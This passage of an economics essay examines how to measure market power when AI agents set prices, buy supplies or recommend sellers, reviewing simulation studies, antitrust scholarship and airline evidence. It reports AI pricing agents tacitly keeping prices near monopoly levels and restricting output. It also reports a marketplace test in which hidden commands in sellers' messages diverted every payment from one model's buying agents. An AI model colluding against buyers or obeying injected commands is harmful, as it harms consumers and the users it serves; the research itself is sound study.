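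Garra then tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a program that deducted expected damages from a seller's profit when its prices stayed above the benchmark, without showing the agent the calculation. The third was an additional seller that charged random prices around $1.47. The prices below are averages over the last 50 rounds of seven runs, with the corresponding Lerner index in brackets.

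| Remedy | Cautious instructions | Aggressive instructions | Competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 (0.42) | $1.40 (0.28) | $1.47 (0.32) |
| Warning | $1.58 (0.37) | $1.45 (0.31) | $1.47 (0.32) |
| Expected damages | $1.51 (0.34) | $1.43 (0.30) | $1.47 (0.32) |
| Third seller | $1.33 (0.25) | $1.29 (0.22) | $1.38 (0.28) |

Without a remedy, the cautious sellers' price was 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The aggressive sellers charged slightly less than the competitive level, even though the model, costs and customers were the same. They could have made more money by raising their prices, so their low Lerner index reflects poor pricing as well as competition. In the original experiment, GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, and some prices under the cautious instructions exceeded the monopoly level.

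The third seller lowers the benchmark as well as the price, so the same price would indicate more market power after it enters than before. Of Garra's remedies, only adding this seller changed the HHI much, reducing it to roughly 3,500 at the average prices under the cautious instructions. Expected damages had a large effect on the cautious sellers' prices, but the two sellers would still have an HHI of about 5,000. With seven runs for each combination, the ranking of the remedies is only tentative. The damages program also needs the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate.

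A high Lerner index does not explain why sellers avoid undercutting each other. To investigate the reason, Fish and colleagues reset GPT-4 agents to an earlier round and replaced their notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agents then charged more than they had the first time. This is better evidence of a motive than the notes alone, because the researchers changed the notes and observed the effect on prices.

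A model's results in one setting may not hold in another. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested twelve models in the same kind of market and found that the wording of market information could raise or lower profits, sometimes to far below the competitive level.

### One model, high and low prices

The largest recent study of deployment, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), found that one model can either keep prices near the monopoly level or drive them down through competition. In the study's market, the products were identical and all customers bought from the cheapest seller. The agents saw a marginal cost of €2, and no customer would pay more than €7.20. By Bertrand's reasoning, two sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to €2.

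In the first deployment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a price every round after reading a record of up to 100 previous rounds, including its rival's prices. In the second, it received a summary every 25 or 50 rounds of its own results, but not its rival's prices. It then gave a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and a program drew prices from those probabilities.

Customers kept an average of 15% of the total gains from trade over five runs with the first deployment, and 95% over ten runs for each interval with the second. These figures imply average prices of about €6.42 and €2.26, and Lerner indices of about 0.69 and 0.12. In both cases, two equally successful sellers would have an HHI of 5,000 over the whole run.

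To find the cause of the difference, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with the $1.47 benchmark and changed one feature of the first deployment at a time, with five runs for each change. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history cut the amount by which prices exceeded the benchmark roughly in half. With all of the second deployment's features, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or about $1.53.

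Hiding prices does not always restore competition. In one run with identical products, only one of the two agents could see its rival's prices. The other learned from its own sales that high prices still attracted customers as long as it priced just below its rival. The market price averaged about €5.20.

Bichler and colleagues also ran markets with more sellers, and two of these show that the HHI can be far higher in a market with a lower price. In one, four agents of the first type ended up charging €7.20 and sharing the profit equally, which implies an HHI of 2,500 and a Lerner index of 0.72. In the other, one such agent competed with two that received summaries and could not see its prices. The market price fell to about €2.30, and the first agent made all the profit. If it also made nearly all the sales, the HHI was close to 10,000. An authority that screened markets by concentration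 would investigate the second market and might leave the first alone. Each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often such outcomes occur.

When all customers go to the cheapest seller, the HHI also depends on the length of the period it covers. In another single run, the price stayed near €7.20. Over the last 100 rounds, one agent matched its rival's price two-thirds of the time and charged slightly less in the other third. Calculating the HHI for each round and averaging the results gives about 6,700, while adding up the sales of all 100 rounds first gives about 5,600. The choice of period matters more for AI agents than for human shopkeepers, because agents can change their prices every few minutes.

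An agent can also gain market share by competing harder. Bichler and colleagues had the agent that updated its prices every 25 rounds compete against four ordinary pricing algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Over 2,000 rounds the agent made 71% to 72% of the profit, mostly by undercutting algorithms that were still experimenting with high prices. Customers kept 72% to 84% of the gains from trade. If each seller's share of sales matched its share of profit, the HHI would be about 5,900, higher than in the market where two agents charged €6.42.

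### Five sellers of different sizes

Large sellers can also raise the price by giving up market share. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 chose how much to produce and how much to invest in reducing its costs. In nine runs with two sellers, the average price over the last 50 of 300 rounds ranged from 110% to over 180% of the competitive benchmark. Some sellers produced about half as much as they would have under competition.

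GPT-4 reached the competitive benchmark in all three runs against a program that always produced the benchmark quantity, and in all three against a program that chose its best response to the previous round. Deshpande and Jacobson also calculated that if both sellers had switched to their best responses at any point, production would have returned to the competitive level within about three rounds on average. They conclude that the agents restricted output deliberately. Their evidence makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply failed to find the most profitable quantity, but agents might learn that low output is profitable without planning to collude.

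Another experiment had five sellers whose market shares under competition would be 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, for an HHI of 2,500. In three runs, the average price was 12% to 32% above the benchmark. The four larger sellers produced less than they would have under competition, while the smallest produced more and made over twice its competitive profit.

Under this pattern, the HHI can fall while the price rises. Suppose the four larger sellers each cut their output by 20% and the smallest increases its output by half. The largest seller's share falls from 35% to about 34%, the smallest seller's share rises from 5% to 9%, and the HHI drops to about 2,350. Total output falls by 16.5%, so buyers pay a higher price.

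When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest sellers, which together had 60% of the market, with programs that always chose their best response, the price returned almost to the benchmark. The remaining sellers were still GPT-4 agents. Individual market shares, unlike the HHI, were useful here for identifying the sellers whose conduct most affected the price.

### A market of twenty models

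With many sellers, a few can take most of the profit while the HHI stays low. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 different models ran competing retail businesses. Each started with $22,500 and, over six rounds, bid for stock at auctions, set retail prices and wrote advertising slogans. Each simulated customer noticed only some of the sellers, depending partly on how well their slogans matched the customer's tastes, and bought from the cheapest of those.

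During a typical simulation, the combined share of the four largest sellers rose and the number of active models fell, but the HHI stayed in what Zheng and colleagues call the competitive range. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a profit of $36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash $26,104. Together with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took about 73% of the 20 models' total profit.

The figures are compatible because profits were more unequal than sales. Dividing each model's average profit by its average profit margin gives an estimate of its revenue. Shares of this estimated revenue give an HHI of just under 1,000, which American authorities would not regard as concentrated, while profit shares give about 1,730, near the top of the moderately concentrated range.

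It is unclear how much of this is market power. Zheng and colleagues do not compare prices with a competitive benchmark, and the leading four had net profit margins of only 10% to 19%. Demsetz's explanation, that good firms grow because they are good, fits the results at least as well as market power does. The winners also benefited from very weak rivals. One model made no valid bids in any run, so it never had anything to sell. The leaders' advantage might disappear if every shop could switch to the best model, but the simulation did not allow that.

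### Which measure changes with which conduct?

The HHI and the Lerner index respond to different kinds of conduct, and in several cases they move in opposite directions. The table includes both the experiments and the worked examples.

| What the sellers do | HHI | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices together and keep equal shares | Stays the same | Rises |
| Divide products and restrict output | Rises in each product but may not change overall | Rises |
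| Divide products without restricting output | Rises in each product but may not change overall | Stays about the same or falls |
| Hold back output while a small rival expands | Can fall | Rises |
| Undercut slower rivals | Rises | Falls |

To find out whether AI sellers are charging too much, one should first compare the Lerner index with a competitive benchmark. The HHI for each product helps detect market division, which the Lerner index alone can't distinguish from other causes of high prices. If both measures rise above their benchmarks, there is good reason to investigate how the sellers divided the market. If only the HHI does, as when an agent undercuts its rivals, the first thing to check is whether those rivals can catch up.

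These measures are much easier to calculate in a simulation, where the researcher chooses the marginal cost. Suppose two real sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.92 and their marginal cost is $1, but an analyst estimates it at $1.30. The estimated Lerner index is 0.32, the same value the analyst would expect under competition. A 30% error in the cost would therefore hide complete collusion, and errors of this size are plausible, given the disputes over American markups. The analyst would also have to estimate demand to calculate the benchmark, and decide which products belong in the market.

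The simulated sellers also have few ways to gain power. They can change a price, quantity, bid, investment or slogan, but they can't buy a rival, sign an exclusive contract with a supplier, enter another market or lobby a government. Claude Fable 5's plan to become its competitor's wholesaler would have been impossible in any of these experiments. The simulated customers follow fixed formulas, whereas real customers may also be AI agents. An agent that charged the competitive price in all these markets might still seek power by other means if it could.

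## What if the influence does not show in a price?

Every seller in those simulations charged a price, and the researchers knew each seller's costs. But many AI services are free to the user, and some AI agents sell nothing and only decide what other people buy.

### Free and nearly free services

The Lerner index divides by the price, so it is undefined when the price is zero. It gives absurd values when the price is just above zero. If an answer costs 2 cents to supply and sells for a tenth of a cent, the index is −19, whether the developer has one user or every user in the country.

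AI agents that are free to use may become common. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?* that developers may fund agents through advertising or bundle them with phones and delivery services, because software costs almost nothing to copy. One could still calculate a Lerner index for the advertisements, but it would measure power over advertisers, not over the people who take the agent's advice.

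If a service has a price but hardly any marginal cost, L is close to 1 almost regardless of how much competition there is. Suppose 100 sellers compete on quantity on the drinks street. If a can costs them $1, they sell it for about $1.06, and L is 0.06. If it costs them 1 cent, they sell it for about 8 cents, and L is 0.87, although in both cases they make 6 or 7 cents a can and the HHI is 100 points. At a cost of 1 cent, two sellers would charge $2.34 and a monopolist about $3.51, but L would be 0.996 and 0.997 respectively. Any real estimate of costs would be too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

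In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) accepts that margins are the more correct measure in principle, but considers them hard to apply to digital products for this reason. He adds that there is no workable way to include the fixed cost of developing a product that is still changing.

He also finds market shares less reliable in digital markets, because buyers and rivals respond more strongly there. Under the Landes and Posner formula, a firm with 70% of a market has an L of 0.30 if the elasticity of demand is 2 and its rivals' supply elasticity is 1. If those elasticities are 6 and 10, its L is 0.08, and a firm with the whole market would have an L of only 0.17.

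Shares can also change suddenly when a product is free, switching is easy and people use several products at once. Hovenkamp cites the rise of TikTok in social media and of Grok and DeepSeek in AI. He would therefore require higher, lasting shares as proof of power and look for other evidence that connects them to power.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that show both a sudden shift and a lasting lead. Ten simulated users put factual questions to competing models and came to prefer those that had answered correctly. Nobody paid, so the researchers calculated shares from the number of questions each model received. When Qwen3, the most accurate model, joined six others halfway through, it received 36% of the questions, and the HHI rose from 1,941 to 2,430 points. In another simulation, Qwen3 was there from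 the start and already had 52% when DeepSeek V3.2 was added. DeepSeek received 12%, and Qwen3's share rose to 58%. The HHI rose in both cases, even though users had one more model to choose from.

Only past accuracy tied these users to a model, and real users may find it harder to leave. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to find a general-purpose agent harder to give up than a website, because it will have learned their habits over years. Free products can also keep their users for a long time without such memory. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Market Power and Market Share in Antitrust Cases*, recounts that a court found Google's free search engine had more than 90% of its market. His requirement that shares last is sensible, but applying it to a new kind of agent means waiting, and a measure of power is most useful early.

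### A small fall in quality

In *Digital Cluster Markets*, Hovenkamp proposes using changes in quality when there is no price, as the court did in *FTC v. Meta*. The hypothetical-monopolist test then uses a small but significant fall in quality instead of a 5% price rise.

Suppose the developer of a free assistant earns $1 a month per user from advertisements and spends 60 cents per user on computing. Switching to a smaller model that costs 50 cents per user raises the monthly profit per user from 40 to 50 cents. Total profit rises as long as fewer than 20% of users leave.

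It is hard to say how much worse the assistant has become. If it used to answer 90 questions in 100 correctly, a 5% fall in correct answers leaves 85.5 but raises the number of wrong answers from 10 to 14.5, an increase of 45%. Someone who measured quality by errors would call a rise from 10 to 10.5 wrong answers a 5% change. The smaller model may also be faster, which some users would count as an improvement.

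Users notice a price rise, but they may not notice that an agent now compares five shops instead of twenty. If they stay because they haven't noticed the change, the test will suggest that they have no good alternatives when they may have several. There is also less case law on innovation and quality than on price. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Restraints on Innovation*, counts 28 US Supreme Court decisions that state lower prices and higher output together as antitrust's goals, but relatively few decisions by any court on the other two subjects.

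An older version of the price test could partly address this problem because it also considers volume. *Antitrust Market Definition* (Hovenkamp, 2026) quotes the economist Morris Adelman, who asked in 1959 what would happen if sellers raised prices appreciably or curtailed volume. Volume is easy to measure for a free assistant with a daily limit. A developer could cut the limit from 100 questions to 95 for a random group of users and see how many left. However, this would not provide information about people who never reach the limit or about the quality of the 95 answers.

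### Reach instead of sales

Another approach keeps the HHI but replaces sales with something that matters more to the people affected. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (Binns, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) does this for trackers, which are companies whose code on other firms' websites and apps records what visitors do and combines it into a profile. Visitors pay trackers nothing, and a tracker's revenue may have little to do with how many people it can follow.

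The study replaced sales with each tracker's presence on the 5,000 most popular websites, weighted by popularity. Each site counts as 1 divided by its rank, so a tracker on only the first and fourth most popular sites scores 1.25, while a tracker on only the hundred sites ranked 901 to 1,000 scores about 0.1. A tracker's share is its score divided by the sum of all trackers' scores.

The HHI was 200 points with a plain count of websites. Weighting by popularity raised it to about 650, and treating subsidiaries as part of their parent companies raised it to 1,200. Without Google's 2007 purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, the HHI would have been 390 points lower. Google and Facebook had 31% of the reach across the web and apps, but took an estimated 72% of American spending on digital advertising. Somebody who wants to avoid being followed would care more about their reach than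 about their share of spending, which would matter more to an advertiser.

The HHI is less useful for reach than for sales because ten trackers can watch the same visit, while a customer who buys a can from one seller usually doesn't buy it from another. If a new tracker appeared on every site, the HHI would probably fall, even though the old trackers saw as much as before and visitors had one more company following them. Binns and colleagues found in earlier work that some people want as few companies as possible to track them, while others want no single company to know too much. A merger of two trackers could please the first group and alarm the second, so people could disagree even about whether quality had risen or fallen. Cournot's formula doesn't help either, because it connects margins with shares of sales, not of reach.

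One could count the email accounts, calendars or payment cards that an AI agent can use. This count would show what the agent could do, even when the service is free, but not what it does with that access.

### An agent that only buys

A procurement agent chooses suppliers for a company. It sells nothing, so its market share is zero and it has no Lerner index, yet its choices can decide which suppliers stay in business. Companies have begun to sell such agents for road freight, and Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated what might happen if these agents became common.

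In the simulation, 50 companies each used an AI agent to choose among 20 trucking firms over 30 days. Each agent had one load to send per day. It read a list of trucking firms with their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialities, and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked firm with room left, or wasn't sent if all three were full. Firms raised their prices when they had to turn work away. In the basic version, all 50 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and saw all 20 firms. Ten agents were told to put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten speciality, and the last ten were told to weigh everything evenly.

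On the first day, the most popular firm was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The favourite changed when the researchers used a different set of trucking firms, but not when they switched the model to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the set they describe in most detail, the favourite was the cheapest of the established firms with high reliability.

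The favourite could not carry everyone's goods. In one run its price reached the simulation's upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Agents whose first choice was full or too expensive tried cheap, unrated newcomers, which then earned ratings. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the companies' gains from shipping.

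Ezaki and colleagues measured concentration mainly by the share of first choices that went to the three most popular firms, with recent days counting more. Random choice would give 0.18. When GPT agents saw three to ten firms at a time, the average share at the end of the month was between 0.26 and 0.31. It rose to 0.40 with 15 firms and 0.43 with all 20. Gemini agents reached 0.51, and Claude agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 however many firms they saw.

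These figures are top-three shares, not HHIs. With 20 firms, a top-three share of 0.43 could mean an HHI from about 810 to 1,530 points. That whole range is below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Longer lists led to more concentration because they put the favourite in front of more agents. When lists were short and drawn at random, most agents didn't see the favourite on a given day, so they couldn't choose it. Concentration rose with longer lists even though agents who saw the favourite picked it only 14% of the time on lists of 20, compared with 57% on lists of three. The platform, rather than any agent, decides the length of the list, which gives it a large influence on the market.

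The most effective remedy was to show how much room each firm had left that day, which reduced the top-three share from 0.46, the average over a larger set of runs, to 0.29. Ezaki and colleagues also calculated an HHI for each day's first choices, and on the first day it fell from 3,100 points to 1,100. The companies' gains from shipping doubled, largely because few loads now went undelivered. Shuffling the list or displaying each firm's popularity had no clear effect. Dividing the companies among the three developers' models lowered the top-three share only slightly, to 0.41, which could be chance.

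All 50 agents had nearly identical instructions, so the rush on the first day is close to a worst case. The trucking firms also followed a fixed pricing rule, whereas real firms would try to appeal to the agents.

### Fast sellers and false claims

A seller may win an agent's business without being the best choice for the buyer. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, AI agents searched for restaurants and home repairs, messaged the businesses' agents and could accept offers. In one comparison of six models, five took the first offer they received in 80% to 100% of cases, and the sixth accepted none. Replying quickly could therefore help a restaurant more than serving better food.

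Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases here too. Most models still contacted only a few businesses as the number of results rose from 3 to 100. The value customers got from their purchases fell from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4, which often approached businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. With GPT-4.1 it fell only from 1,850 to 1,700.

Microsoft also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards or reviews, and others hid commands for the customer's agent in their messages. The hidden commands diverted every payment to the cheating business when the agent ran on GPT-4o, but no trick worked on Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be harder to fool or less quick to accept offers.

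### Who has the power in such a market?

An HHI of 3,100 across the trucking firms correctly indicates that the market has changed. But the index is calculated from those firms' shares, so a reader would look for the power in the firm with the largest share. That firm had only posted a good price and a good rating. It had some market power, because it could charge more for a while, but the agents kept choosing it only as long as its terms met their criteria.

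One could calculate the HHI for the buyers instead. It is 200 if each of the 50 companies counts as a buyer with 2% of the loads, and 10,000 if all the agents count as one buyer because they run on the same model. As with the 14 shops that ran on one model, the higher figure would be right only if the agents pursued a common aim. These agents had similar tastes but no common aim, since each was trying to get its own company's goods delivered.

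The Lerner index has the same problem. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, describe a simple rule for recommending offers, which gives each offer a score:

score = value to the buyer − α × price

The number α is the weight on price. At α = 1 the rule picks the offer that leaves the buyer best off, and at α = 0 it ignores price. Suppose trucking firm A offers a delivery worth $1,000 to the buyer for $600, and firm B offers one worth $1,200 for $900. An agent with α = 1 scores them at 400 and 300 and picks A. An agent with α = 0.5 scores them at 700 and 750 and picks B, which leaves the buyer $100 worse off even though neither firm has changed its price.

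B can then charge more. If A's price stays at $600, an agent with α = 1 would hire B only below $800, while an agent with α = 0.5 would hire it at any price below $1,000. With a marginal cost of $700, B's highest possible L rises from about 0.13 to 0.30. The agent's influence appears here in B's price, so an economist would record it as B's market power.

### Counting the purchases an agent steers

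A more direct measure is the share of purchases an agent steers, which are those that would have gone to a different seller without it. Suppose an agent handles 60 of the 100 purchases in a market, and 45 of those 60 would have gone to the same sellers anyway. The agent steers the other 15, or 15% of all purchases in the market.

Calculating the 60% requires only records of who placed each order, but the 15% requires much more. Franck and Peitz define "recommendation power" as control over which sellers buyers notice, where those sellers depend on the recommender to reach buyers. To assess it, they want to know how visible each seller was, how visibility affected choices, what would have happened under another rule, why the recommender treated sellers differently, and whether anyone was harmed. For a buying agent, answering these questions requires logs of the offers it saw and rejected,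 its instructions, records of any payments from sellers, and preferably an experiment that sends a random sample of orders to a different agent or back to the buyer. Developers, platforms and deployers hold most of these data.

An agent's measured influence also depends on what it is compared with. On the first day of the freight simulation, the GPT agents steered a large share of orders to one firm compared with random choice, but far fewer compared with Claude or Gemini agents, since all three models had the same favourite. Franck and Peitz reject an unsorted list as a benchmark because selecting offers is part of the service. They also warn that holding the market fixed and letting prices and sellers adjust can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a rule is harmful. In the freight market, a measurement on the first day would have greatly overstated the favourite's lasting advantage.

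An agent with no power can also have a high steered share. The GPT-4o agents that obeyed hidden commands redirected every payment, but the cheating business decided where the money went.

A more general reply is that an agent that follows its user's wishes has little power of its own. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, which acts for one side, from a go-between, which deals with both and may serve itself. Their "agent advocates" would be representatives controlled by the user, while "platform agents" would serve the company that runs them. If a business asks its agent for the cheapest truck rated above 0.8 and the agent finds it, the agent has changed which firm gets the work. But if power is the ability to get one's way, the power belongs to the business, because it got what it asked for.

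This reply is right about narrow instructions, but many instructions are broad. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, with buying one, where dozens of things matter and the buyer can't list them all. An agent told to "weigh all factors evenly" has to decide for itself how many dollars a better rating is worth, which amounts to choosing α. Even if it chooses in good faith, its choice might shift a lot of business.

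Being able to get another agent easily also does not help the user much. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites models by the economist Massimo Motta in which a platform that favours its own products reduces total welfare even though buyers and sellers could manage without it.

An agent's power depends on how far it could depart from its user's wishes before the user noticed and replaced it. A researcher could adapt the quality test to measure this by having an agent send one order in twenty to the second-best seller and counting how many users object or leave. If most do, the agent has little room to depart from its users' wishes, however many purchases it handles. The freight agents had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and a typical justification was that the firm offered the best overall value. A user who read only that could not tell whether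 it was true.

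## Can small shares in many markets add up to great power?

The freight agents all worked in one market, but copies of a capable AI agent could run many kinds of business at once. Suppose one actor makes 3% of the sales in each of 200 markets. It adds 3², or 9, points to each market's HHI. If ten local firms split the rest of each market equally, each HHI is about 950, a level American authorities would not regard as concentrated.

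Treating the 200 markets as one doesn't help. If they are the same size, the actor has 3% of their combined sales and still adds 9 points to the HHI. The combined HHI is only about 14, although the actor is over 60 times as large as any other firm.

If 200 unrelated firms held these positions, the HHI in each market would be the same. So any extra power the actor has must come from doing what 200 separate firms could not. As with the shops that ran on one model, the positions belong to one actor only if a person or an AI can direct them all towards one aim.

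### Retaliation in another market

Economists call it multimarket contact when the same firms compete in several markets. A firm that cuts its price in one market may then face retaliation in all of them. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out when such contact helps firms keep prices high.

Suppose firms A and B sell identical goods in two towns. At the monopoly price, each town yields a total profit of $100 a month. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole $100 for one month, but after that the two compete and neither makes a profit. Each firm values a dollar next month at 60 cents today, so an income of $1 every month, starting now, is worth $2.50.

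In the first town, A has 70% of the customers and B has 30%. B's $30 a month there is worth $75, so B would rather undercut A and take $100. In the second town the positions are reversed, and A would undercut B. But if undercutting in either town starts a price war in both, a firm that undercuts does best to do it in both towns at once, taking $200. Each firm's combined $100 a month from the two towns is worth $250, so neither undercuts. Prices stay high in both towns, and the HHI is 5,800 in each with or without the threat of a wider price war.

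The threat works because each firm is strong where the other is weak. If their positions were the same everywhere, adding towns would multiply the gain from cheating and the loss from retaliation by the same number. An actor with 3% of every market is in this position. At the monopoly price it would earn $3 a month in each town, worth $7.50, against the $100 it could take by undercutting. With 200 towns it would compare $1,500 with $20,000, and the temptation would be just as strong. The actor also needs to meet the same rivals in more than one town, because there is no multimarket contact if every town has different local firms.

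Most of the evidence comes from airlines, which compete with each other on many routes. In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto and Williams studied 17 American airlines on more than 6,000 routes between 2006 and 2008. Airlines with as little contact as Delta and Alaska, which shared 35 routes, did not cooperate on fares, while those with as much as Delta and US Airways, which shared 1,150, cooperated almost perfectly. Airlines choose their routes, so contact could be correlated with other causes of high fares. To isolate the effect of contact, they used the number of airport gates each airline controlled, which affects where it flies but is hard to change quickly.

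They also found that their estimates of marginal cost were 40% higher when they assumed ordinary price competition. On a $200 ticket with a true marginal cost of $100, an error of that size would lower the Lerner index from 0.50 to 0.30. An analyst who ignored contact across routes would therefore miss much of the market power on each route.

GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, covers seven studies of how contact affects fares or service, all of which found higher fares or worse service. In one of the stronger studies, a 30-percentage-point increase in contact raised the cheapest fares by 6.5% to 14.5%. In another, further increases had little effect once contact was already very high. Orchinik and Remer (2023) found that the extra contact created by four mergers raised fares on many routes that the merging airlines had not both served. A merger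 does not by itself change the HHI on such a route, so a screen based on concentration would not flag it.

Higher fares don't prove that airlines are threatening each other, though. *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact* (Arie, Markovich and Varela, 2012) showed that a change in contact can alter the quantity a firm supplies in a market by as much as 50% without any collusion. *Market Power Spillovers Across Airline Routes* (Dix and Orzach, 2022) points to shared capacity and economies of scale as other links between routes. For instance, an airline that faces a new rival on one route might move a plane to another.

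The effect also varies by industry. In *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) studied two food companies that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. They estimated that a link between the two markets would make little difference to how high the companies could keep prices. One likely reason is that the companies, unlike A and B in the two towns, did not each have an advantage in a different market.

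For pricing algorithms, the one direct test points against the theory. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program sorted customers into segments and set a price for each, so the segments worked like separate markets. The programs colluded less as the number of segments grew, whereas the theory would predict no change or more collusion. But in the main version, each program received only the customer's segment, not its rival's past prices, so it couldn't punish a price cut in one segment by cutting prices in another. An agent based on a language model could remember the cut and respond in any segment.

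An agent's objective may matter too. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, showed that multimarket contact always helps firms collude if each extra dollar matters less to a firm the more it already earns. By extension, an agent whose deployer wants a steady income might be easier to deter than one told to maximise total profit.

An authority measuring multimarket contact between AI agents would have to count the markets in which the same two agents set prices, and find out whether either agent may change a price in one market because of events in another. Two models whose copies compete on behalf of hundreds of separately owned shops have no such contact as long as each copy works only for its own shop. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) describes firms that collude by staying out of each other's territories. A count of shared markets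 would miss this collusion, because a market share of zero would be part of the arrangement.

### Cash, data and combined threats

An actor in many markets can also use profits from some to cover losses in another. Suppose each of the 200 markets has sales of $1 million a year and every seller keeps 10% of its sales as profit. The actor makes $3,000 in each market and $600,000 in total, while a local firm makes $9,700. The actor could lose $50,000 a year in one market, more than five times a local rival's profit, and still keep about nine-tenths of its total profit. None of 200 separate firms with 3% each could cover that loss from its own earnings.

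To profit from driving out rivals, the actor must usually raise its price later without attracting new competitors. A rival with good prospects might also borrow enough to survive. But the actor could also gain in the other 199 markets, where local firms might learn that undercutting it is expensive. The HHI would rise only after the rivals had lost customers, so bank transfers between the actor's businesses would be an earlier sign.

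Airlines are a milder real example. Their credit cards earn them money that helps them through bad years, and the rewards keep passengers loyal. Some people GAO interviewed said this favours large airlines, because consumers find smaller airlines' cards less attractive.

It is less certain that data from many markets adds up to great power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that companies collect valuable data through billions of transactions that each seem unimportant, and that firms' data holdings become more powerful when combined. That is plausible, since an agent that sells groceries and arranges loans would know more about a customer than either business alone. But theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure the effect. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the seller with finer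 data on its customers got its rival to keep prices high, but did not necessarily make more profit.

Finally, the actor can threaten to end several dealings with the same firm at once. Suppose a bakery sells bread to a shop, borrows from a lender and uses a delivery service, and would lose $2,000 a year if it had to replace any one of them. Three separate firms could each demand a concession worth up to $2,000. If one actor ran all three, it could demand that the bakery stop supplying a competing shop, even if that cost the bakery $5,000, because replacing all three would cost $6,000. The actor might have only 3% of the city's bread purchases, lending and deliveries.

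### Adding up sales across an economy

Aggregate concentration is the share of a whole economy's sales, assets or jobs that belongs to its largest firms. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means estimated in 1932 that 200 companies held nearly half the assets of all American corporations outside banking. In an economy with total sales of $1 billion, the actor with 3% of each of 200 markets, each with sales of $1 million, sells $6 million, or 0.6% of the total. If a different firm held the 3% share in each market, each firm would have 0.003% of the total.

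Unlike the HHI in each market, this measure distinguishes one owner from 200 separate owners. But it is a poor guide to what an owner can do with its size. The figure would still be 0.6% if the actor held a third of each of 18 markets, where it might well control prices.

A firm's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP. If GDP is $500 million, the actor's Domar weight is 1.2%. The weights of all firms add up to more than 100%, because sales include goods that other firms use as inputs, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that in an efficient economy, a 1% rise in a firm's productivity raises total output by about 1% times its Domar weight. For the actor, that would be about 0.012%, including the benefit to customers further along the supply chain.

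Hulten's rule works for small changes in productivity, but power often depends on what would happen if a firm stopped supplying altogether. An electricity company and a chain of clothes shops with equal sales have equal Domar weights, yet a city could manage without the clothes shops for much longer than it could without electricity.

To find suppliers like the electricity company, one has to look at who relies on whom. Suppose 40 shops buy from one wholesaler, which spends 1% of its budget on an AI agent that plans its deliveries. If nobody at the wholesaler can plan them and the shops have no other source, all 40 depend on that agent, though it doesn't appear in their accounts. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, three economists who study how states use trade to exert pressure, show that such links make some sectors more valuable to control than others.

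Analysts could apply these measures to AI agents without new mathematics, but they would need data that identify the agent behind each order. For an agent that buys, they could replace sales with the value of the purchases it decides on. This would extend the Domar weight beyond its standard use, and Hulten's result would not automatically apply.

### Control through chains of ownership

An actor can also control companies it only partly owns. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a retailer. The investor is entitled to about 31% of the retailer's profits (0.60 × 0.51) but can outvote everyone else at both companies.

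Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced such chains across the world. They started with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database and followed shareholdings in both directions, which gave them a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders. They then assigned full control of a company to any shareholder with more than half of it, and none to the others. An owner's network control is

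c<sub>i</sub> = Σ C<sub>ij</sub> (v<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>)

Here C<sub>ij</sub> is owner i's control over company j, which is 1 or 0 under the majority rule, v<sub>j</sub> is the company's own revenue, and c<sub>j</sub> is its network control over other companies. The investor in the example controls a holding company that has no revenue of its own but has network control of $1 billion, so the investor's network control is also $1 billion. When companies own shares in each other, this formula counts some control more than once, so Vitali and colleagues developed a correction.

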